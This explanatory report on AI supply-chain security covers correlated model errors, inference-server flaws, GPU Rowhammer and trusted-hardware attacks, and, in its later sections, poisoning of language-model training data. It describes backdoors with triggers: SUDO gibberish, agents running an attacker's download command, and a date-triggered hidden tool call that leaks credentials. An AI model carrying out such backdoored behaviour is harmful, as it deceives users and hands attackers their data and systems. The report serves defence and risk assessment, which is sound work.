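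Independence is a pessimistic assumption for a chain of services. If the six services always failed together, the assistant would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 52. Or suppose 20 maintainers each look after ten of the 200 packages, and the only risk is a 0.1% yearly chance that someone steals a given maintainer's account. The chance of any compromise falls to about 2%, but each theft now affects ten packages. Assuming independence is optimistic for backups, and this error is more dangerous because people rely on backups when something else has already failed. Leveson and Thomas give an example from aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one incident, a separate system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery malfunction had shut down that system's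 power unit.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Using two AI models protects against wrong answers only if they tend to be wrong about different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this on over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

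One pair of models, sold by Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

Choosing models from different families seems to help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models and used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to judge whether it accepted each claim. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the joint error in the formula also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate second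 model may help more than a more different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and found no distinguishably higher correlation between models from the same family than between the others.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared the answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.39), where n is the number of judges, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote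 of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers attempted a set of maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The true gap could be smaller, because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems and a mistake in the official answers could make every model appear wrong.

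Some pairs seem nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The tasks and measurements differed, so neither number is a fixed property of the two companies' models. The retailer would learn more by giving a few hundred of its own customers' questions to both suppliers and counting the shared mistakes. All these studies tested language models, so they are weaker evidence about numerical forecasters like the water company's.

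### When many organisations use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent but less precise judgements would. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

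Part of that gap may be legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly with every employer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity, and they warn against quick analogies with crops. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he is not hostile to the idea.

The case against monoculture seems stronger for infrastructure than for hiring, because infrastructure operators often back each other up. Suppose five neighbouring water companies use forecasters fine-tuned from the same open-weight model, and all five underestimate demand in the same heatwave. A company that runs short would normally ask its neighbours for water, but they are short too. Finance has a similar problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents traded, and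 their shared behaviour left a risk that spreading investments could not remove.

### How flaws spread through models and code

Models inherit flaws from the models they descend from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, and found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 public code repositories. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, of which the database had flagged 43. More of the new models may have inherited flaws. For example, one text classifier had 24 descendants, only four of which had moved to a safer file format, and scanners had not checked most of the 24. But a flag doesn't prove that anyone planted an attack, and the flagged model referenced most often was a test file from Hugging Face itself.

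Weaknesses can also pass between models through training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that after several models had trained on one stronger model's answers, fewer distinct attacks were needed to break the whole group.

In one of the clearest cases, developers spread a flaw by copying code between inference servers, the software that runs a model and answers requests. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in Meta's inference code that could let an outsider run commands on the server. Oligo, which sells security software, then found nearly the same flaw in servers from NVIDIA, Modular and two open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its version in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA fixed theirs in May 2025,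 and Modular followed in June. SGLang's fixes were still incomplete when Oligo published its findings. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so a company that patches only critical flaws might have ignored it if it relied on the lower score. A deployer that rented models from two hosts with different server software could still have been exposed to the same flaw at both.

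Similar flaws appear even where nobody copied anything. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, examined 251 published vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure software. Seven separate projects let an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chose. The team then used eight known vulnerabilities to guide an automated search of other projects and found more than 20 new ones. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that AI coding models repeat the same security mistakes in unrelated applications, so two suppliers who write their software separately but with the same model may end up with the same flaws.

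### When sharing is safer than diversity

Avoiding shared components has drawbacks too. Suppose the retailer has two services that could either share one well-maintained package, with a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, or use separate, less well-maintained packages, each with a 1% yearly chance. These rates are again illustrative.

| | One shared package | Two separate packages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one service is compromised | 0.1% | 2% |
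| Chance that both are compromised | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If either service could leak the whole customer database, sharing a package is about 20 times safer. If the retailer needs only one of the two services to keep working, separate packages are ten times safer, provided their compromises are independent.

Research on ordinary software gives mixed evidence on whether diversity improves security. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites a study of 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, which found large potential security gains from running several different systems together. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that diversity doesn't always improve security, because the effect depends heavily on how secure the alternatives are. It also found that assuming that vulnerabilities are independent exaggerates the benefit.

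Sharing a component also makes repairs easier if developers link to it, because a fix to a common package can reach every user through one update. In the ShadowMQ case, developers had copied files instead, so each project had to find and fix the flaw in its own copy.

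## Checking the hardware and computing infrastructure

Customers usually know least about the hardware they share. Neither the water company nor the retailer can open a server in their shared cloud region, but they can question the provider, check what the machines report about themselves, and keep some work on their own equipment.

### From chip design to a rented machine

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI models need, and GPUs are the most common kind. Many firms handle an accelerator before a cloud customer uses it, and problems can arise at every stage.

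| Stage | What someone could alter | What someone could delay or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuit plans, or a block of circuitry licensed from another firm | Licences for design software |
| Fabrication | The patterns that print the circuit, or the software in factory machines | Production slots |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Parts, by swapping or relabelling them | Packaging capacity |
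| Memory | Chips, by substituting inferior ones | Supply to buyers without long contracts |
| Firmware, the device's built-in software | The code that starts and controls the device | Security updates for older models |
| Drivers, which connect the device to the operating system | The code, or the installer | Support for older operating systems |
| Rented cloud machine | Settings, or the software that separates customers | Capacity, or a particular type of chip |

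Altering a circuit during design or fabrication would probably take an insider or a government's resources, and a customer would have almost no way to detect it. Firmware and drivers are easier targets because suppliers keep changing them. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list altered firmware among the main hardware risks, along with side channels, through which a device leaks information by its timing, power use or sound.

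Accidental flaws are more common than planted ones. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to update several products, including the DGX Spark, a small computer for AI work. New Zealand's NCSC recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware, verifying machines as they start, and managing them over a separate network with its own logins. Cloud customers can't do any of this themselves, but they can ask whether their provider does.

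### The 2018 outbreak at TSMC

Malware has already stopped production at the most important chip manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. On 3 August 2018, a virus hit TSMC's computer systems and factory machines in Taiwan. Fortune (2018) reported that it was the first virus to bring down a TSMC facility.

In a statement two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake during software installation for a new machine, which allowed the virus to spread once the machine was on the company's network. About 80% of the affected machines were working again when TSMC issued the statement, and it expected to recover the rest the next day. TSMC's *2018 Annual Report* adds that the new equipment already contained the malware and that the company's firewalls failed to stop it spreading.

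Plexal and the Oxford centre describe the incident as a ransomware attack through a third-party IT provider's software updates, but TSMC's two accounts don't support this. Companies that rely on the later version might audit their IT providers, whereas TSMC introduced an automated system to stop staff installing unprotected machines. The water company could similarly scan each new pump controller on an isolated network before connecting it to the others.

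TSMC first estimated that the outbreak would reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%, but this figure can mislead as a measure of cost because TSMC expected to make up the delayed shipments in the next quarter. The loss it later recorded, NT$2,596 million (US$85 million), is a better measure.

### How a machine shows what it is running

Four techniques help a customer or owner trust a machine. All of them use digital signatures, which someone creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

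The manufacturer signs a hash of the firmware with its private key, and the device uses the matching public key to reject any update with an invalid signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the manufacturer's private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The firmware may still contain flaws, and unless the device blocks downgrades, an attacker could install an old version that has a valid signature and a known weakness.

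Secure boot repeats the check whenever the machine starts. A small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the machine stops. This ensures that the machine starts with approved software, but not that the software stays unchanged afterwards. A remote customer also can't tell whether the check took place.

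Remote attestation gives the customer evidence. Suppose the water company wants to send its pumping records to a rented machine:

1. As the machine starts, a protected part of the chip records the hash of each piece of software that loads.
2. The water company sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip puts the number and the hashes into a report, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
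4. The company checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with its approved list.
5. If everything matches, the company sends the key that decrypts its records.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software. It doesn't prove that the software is safe, and it usually gives no evidence of where the chip is.

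Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption covers stored data and data in transit, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and a cloud administrator could then read it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area that encrypts its memory and keeps out the rest of the machine's software. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, a TEE can hide a computation from the cloud provider and sign an attestation that it ran the customer's code. A TEE doesn't correct faults in that code, so a tampered forecasting model would still give the same bad schedules.

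### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to withstand an attacker who controls all the other software on a server. TEEs offer much less protection against an attacker who can also open the case. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also needed control of the server's operating system. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

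The attack works because memory encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can notice when values repeat and gradually work out what they are. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating.

With that key they could forge attestation reports on other computers. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work with no TEE protection. A customer that accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor therefore relies on the physical security of all of them, including those at sites it doesn't know about.

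The processor makers don't regard this as a flaw they should fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) puts such physical attacks outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

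This position is reasonable for a large data centre with guards and cameras, where few people could tamper with a server unnoticed, but it is less reassuring for a small hosting firm whose own staff might be the attackers. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from a list of known processors. The water company could ask its provider whether it supports either check.

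### Sharing a GPU with strangers

Some cloud providers let several customers take turns on one GPU, which lowers the price. The customers' data may then sit side by side in the same memory. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and reading one row rapidly can disturb neighbouring rows until some bits flip. Security researchers call this a Rowhammer attack.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. A single flipped bit in a model's weights reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, with error correction turned off. Some cloud customers can turn it off themselves to gain speed and memory.

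NVIDIA's main advice was to leave error correction on. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but it can miss three. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to flip up to 23,500 times as many bits, so that two or three sometimes fell in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, an ordinary user could crash the card about once an hour. After around four days of preparation, the same user could take full control of the host computer.

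If each of those crashes takes 20 minutes to recover from, about the upper limit on cloud systems, an attacker who resumed after every reset could keep the card out of use for a quarter of the time. The attack can also use up the spare memory a card keeps for repairs. On the A6000 this took up to 18 hours, after which the card reports itself as due for replacement.

The attack worked on four workstation cards of one generation. It failed on the newer cards the team tested and on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most data-centre accelerators. The large model behind the retailer's assistant probably runs on HBM cards. The water company's smaller model could well run on a cheap workstation card, so the company has more reason than the retailer to ask which card it is renting. Three of the four cards in the study were rented, and their provider offered no way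 to turn on error correction.

Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA and the major cloud companies in April 2026. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's public notice to 21 August. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, summarises the notice for its members. Updating the driver isn't enough. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but together with an IOMMU, a component that limits the parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It also recommends using data-centre cards for sensitive work and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets.

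NVIDIA says an IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The Toronto team took over a host with its IOMMU on, but this required an error that the card's error correction missed, and they found only one. With the IOMMU off, they could use 26 of the 94 errors the card had detected. Following NVIDIA's advice therefore makes a takeover much harder but does not rule it out.

Google seems to have been less worried about an earlier attack of this type. It offered the researchers a $600 reward, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000.

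Software flaws can also break the separation between customers, and they are often easier to exploit. Many providers run customers' programs in containers, which are packages of software that share the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it usually gives stronger separation. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. Anyone who could run a container of their own design on a shared machine could take over the host and reach other customers' data and models. NVIDIA released a fix, which providers then had to install.

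A deployer should ask its provider whether customers share a card, a server or an operating system. For sensitive work, the deployer can pay for its own machine.

### Owned, rented and edge hardware

| | Owned server | Rented cloud machine | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Owner chooses the chips, settings and location | Provider chooses most of them | Owner chooses the device, but its maker controls the firmware |
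| Patching | Owner's staff do it, if they have time | Provider patches the host; customer patches its own software | Often slow, and sometimes needs a site visit |
| Cost | High at the start, then low | Low at the start, then by the hour | Low per device, but there may be hundreds |
| Isolation | No outside customers; depends on the owner's network | Depends on the provider, unless the customer pays for a dedicated machine | No outside customers, but thieves and vandals may reach it |

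Renting is usually cheaper for occasional use. Suppose a server with a GPU costs £30,000, lasts five years, and needs £6,000 a year for power and maintenance. That comes to £12,000 a year. If a similar rented machine costs £3 an hour, owning becomes cheaper above 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day. The water company runs its forecasting model for an hour a day, so it would pay about £1,100 a year to rent. It might still buy a server if it needs the model during a cloud outage.

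Edge devices often outlast their makers' support, and Plexal and the Oxford centre warn that unsupported hardware remains in use in critical systems. Suppose a maker supports a sensor gateway for seven years after launch. If the water company buys the gateway two years after launch and keeps it for 15 years, the gateway will get no security updates for the last ten. Secure boot doesn't help, because the outdated firmware still has a valid signature.

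Before buying a device, the company should find out when support for it will end and record the date in its inventory. If the company can't afford to replace an old device, it can put it on a separate part of the network and block every connection the device doesn't need. It should first replace devices that outsiders can reach over the internet.

### Concentration and the memory shortage

Buying accelerators from two companies may not protect against a supply failure. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those designed by competing accelerator companies. It also does much of the advanced packaging that joins these processors to their memory. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, and an earthquake, blockade or war there could cut off both suppliers at once.

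Governments can withhold supplies too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. China has required licences to export gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips and other electronics, since August 2023. A British water company is an unlikely target for either government, but it could face delays if one of its suppliers has to wait for a licence.

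A supply failure harms organisations when they need to replace or add machines, as many did in 2026. Machines already in service keep working. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make nearly all advanced memory chips, and AI data centres have been buying them faster than the factories can produce them.

In *Forecast*, written for the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) expected memory supply in 2026 to fall only 6.3% short of demand but prices to rise by 125%. A small shortage can raise prices a lot because buyers of servers can't easily use less memory. In February, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the main working memory in computers, would rise by 90–95% in the first quarter. By July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*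 (2026) expected a further rise of 13–18% in the third quarter. The increases had slowed partly because makers of phones and PCs were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

Large buyers have secured much of the future memory supply. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said in August that manufacturers had settled much of their 2027 allocation. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from late November that SK Hynix had sold out through 2029 and that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of supply. TrendForce expects server memory prices to rise every quarter until late 2027, and buyers without long-term agreements to bear most of the increases.

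The water company is one of those buyers, but its cloud provider probably has a long-term agreement. The shortage therefore strengthens the case for renting, although it also makes the company more dependent on one provider.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and thinks a balanced market is unlikely before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). The chief executive of SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Both companies benefit if customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, identifies a risk of future overcapacity, which would leave buyers with long contracts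 paying too much.

### How many spares to keep

An organisation can hold spares to cover its suppliers' lead times, which it can't shorten. Suppose the water company has 40 small computers at its pumping stations, each with a 5% chance of failing in a year. It expects two failures a year and orders a replacement after each one.

If replacements take six weeks, the average number on order at any time is 2 × 6/52, or about 0.23. If a shortage stretches the wait to 39 weeks, the average is 1.5. When failures are independent, the number on order follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, unrelated events. At least one station is without a working computer whenever the number on order exceeds the number of spares that the company normally holds:

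| Spares | Chance that a station is without a computer, six-week wait | Same chance, 39-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 78% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 6.6% |
| 4 | Under 0.01% | 1.9% |

One spare is enough for most purposes when replacements arrive in six weeks. With a 39-week wait, the company needs four for similar protection, and it should buy them before the shortage starts. It could need fewer if some stations can work without a computer for months, because staff could move those computers to stations that need them more.

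The calculation doesn't cover common-cause failures. A faulty firmware update sent to all 40 would use up four spares immediately, so the company should update one station first and wait a few days before updating the others.

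## Checking training data and models made by others

Remote attestation can show that a rented machine is running the software its customer approved, but the customer still has to decide which files to approve. When the water company's contractor delivers a new version of the forecasting model, three very different things could be wrong with it, and a check that finds one will usually miss the others.

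| Danger | Example at the water company | Checks that help | Checks that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file runs malicious code when someone loads it | It installs a program that copies control-room passwords | A file format that holds only weights; loading the file on an isolated computer; malware scanning | Testing the forecasts, which may be excellent |
| The weights carry unwanted behaviour | The model underestimates demand whenever a certain pattern of readings appears | Records of who made the model and from what; backdoor scans; limits outside the model | Malware scanning; hashes |
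| The model is unfit for the job | It learned from mild summers and fails in a heatwave | Tests on the company's own records, including extreme days | Hashes and signatures |

Most of the research concerns unwanted behaviour in the weights, which ordinary software checks handle worst. (Instructions hidden in documents that a model reads while working are a separate problem.)

### Choosing and controlling the data

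Data poisoning is tampering with data so that a model that trains on it or reads it behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In joint guidance with New Zealand's NCSC and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says that prevention is often more effective than detection for data.

Prevention starts with choosing a good source. The water company's own archive is one, because the company knows which sensors feed it and who can edit it. If the contractor also wants weather records from an outside service, those should first go to an isolated computer, where automated tests check for malicious content, impossible temperatures, duplicates and missing hours. Only data that passes should move to the training system.

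The contractor can calculate a hash for each batch as it leaves quarantine and check it again before every training run, which would reveal any later change. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, this wouldn't reveal changes made before the source published the data. Lineage records list every change to a dataset since its creation, with the person or program that made it, so the contractor could find every model trained on a bad batch. Tools that track lineage thoroughly are still in development.

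Labelling contractors need tighter control than other suppliers of data, because their job is to change it. Suppose a labelling firm marks faulty sensor readings in the pumping records so that the model won't learn from them. A malicious or careless worker who marks the highest summer peaks as faults would remove the evenings that matter most. The water company can protect itself fairly cheaply:

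- Keep the unlabelled originals, and give the firm a copy of only the records it needs.
- Store each label with the worker's ID and the date, so that one person's work can come out later.
- Mix in some records whose correct labels the company already knows.
- Ask someone outside the firm to relabel a random sample.

A random sample works well on a dataset of this size. If 250 of 100,000 labels are bad, rechecking 1,200 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the checker must also recognise it as bad. Sampling is less practical for text from the web because the datasets can be much larger. A large language model might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is 260 million documents at an illustrative 1,000 tokens each. A checker would have to read about three million of them to have the same chance of coming across one of 250 bad ones.

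### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

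The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models received proportionally more clean data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

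One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result is more relevant to the water company than the headline figure. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate one, though researchers have studied the practicality of this less.

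The study doesn't show that 250 web pages can turn a commercial assistant against its users. The pretraining experiments left out the later training that makes a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The largest commercial models are much bigger than those in the study. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour, such as inserting flaws in code, which previous work found harder to implant. It also argues that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any documents into a developer's dataset, rather than the number needed.

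### What later studies add

That obstacle may be lower than it sounds. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and found comments on 3.4%. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they planted in copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives an inclusion rate of 0.13%:

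0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which automated commenting software could do. The team only simulated the comments and used one public filtering system, so a commercial developer's rate could be very different. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed poison designed to make a model produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The gibberish attack needs the fewest documents, but it may be among the easiest to remove by accident.

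In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harmful behaviour by training models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then using only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose. One, a programmer's note about a routine fix, mentioned that a certain file path now called for a certain command. That command downloads and runs a script the attacker controls.

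When the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, it did so on 10.5%.

These attacks used 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every attack. Making a model take a dangerous action seems to require many more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

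Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, and found that clean instruction training removed more of the bias from larger models. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points before clean training and by 2.6 points after it. The two teams implanted different behaviours with different kinds of poison, so both results may be right, but it is not yet known which trend applies to the largest commercial models.

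Only the original developer can do much about poisoned web text. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Before choosing a model, the contractor can at least ask whether its publisher does this.

### Files that run code

Serialisation turns a model in a computer's memory into a file that people can share. Python's traditional format, pickle, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. Some of these instructions call functions. Legitimate files use them to create arrays of numbers, but an attacker can specify a function that runs operating-system commands instead. These commands run while Python is loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

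A weight-only format such as safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. The file contains only blocks of numbers and, at the start, a table giving each block's name, size and position. The loading program just copies the numbers into memory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says such safer methods rarely have significant downsides, so the water company has little reason to accept anything else.

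The agency also recommends settings that make a program load nothing but the weights from older types of file. These settings are useful, but they can fail if the program has a relevant bug. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions of the popular machine-learning library before 2.6, a specially made file could run code even with such a setting on.

The rest of a model download can be unsafe even if the weights file is safe. Models often come with scripts that install them or prepare their data, and attackers can put malicious code in these scripts. An attacker can also split malware into pieces and hide them among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan, for other code to reassemble later.

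Measurements of public repositories suggest that dangerous files are a small minority. The 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced make up less than 1% of the public models on Hugging Face, and many of the flags may be false alarms. But scanners also miss some malicious files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 that found people repeatedly uploaded malicious models to popular sharing sites without the sites' checks flagging them. In one case that year, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner hadn't flagged. Their makers had used an unusual compression method and broken the list of instructions partway through. Python runs the instructions in order, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the break.

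### What hashes and signatures prove

Hashes and signatures work for models as they do for firmware. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, and a valid signature shows whose private key signed it. A model usually consists of several files, so the signer should list the hash of every one, including settings and scripts, and sign the list. Otherwise an attacker could change a script without changing the weights.

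If a publisher displays the hash on the download page, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A signature is better protection, provided the water company got the publisher's public key from somewhere other than that page and has identified the right publisher.

A contractor who unknowingly fine-tunes a poisoned model will put a valid signature on the result. The signature would still be useful in a later dispute, because the contractor couldn't easily deny having delivered that file.

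### How a backdoor survives tests and further training

The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On a standard test of command-line tasks, they never issued the malicious command.

Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning might not have helped either. The backdoor barely showed until clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. Two more rounds of clean training left the backdoor's success rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and 92.7%. A contractor's honest work could therefore bring out a fault that the buyer would have found hard to see in the original model.

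Fine-tuning leaves backdoors in place because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the examples it is given. If no example contains the trigger, nothing in the data directly corrects the model's response to it. The adjustments may still weaken the backdoor by chance, as they did in some of Souly and colleagues' tests.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, can also pass on a backdoor, most directly when some of the prompts contain the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may never include it, so distillation probably blocks some backdoors. However, reading the answers for suspicious content is not a reliable safeguard. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes data poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

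Triggers can also be ordinary. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent to leak login details whenever the system date is in 2026. The user sees the same answer either way, because the agent leaks the details through an extra tool call in the background. A tester whose system date was in 2025 would not have found the leak, however many prompts they tried.

### How well detection works

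In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Poisoned models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), among models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner caught 36 of 41 that had learned a fixed response to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, a response that varies from case to case. The scanner does not guarantee detection, and it may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to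 react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

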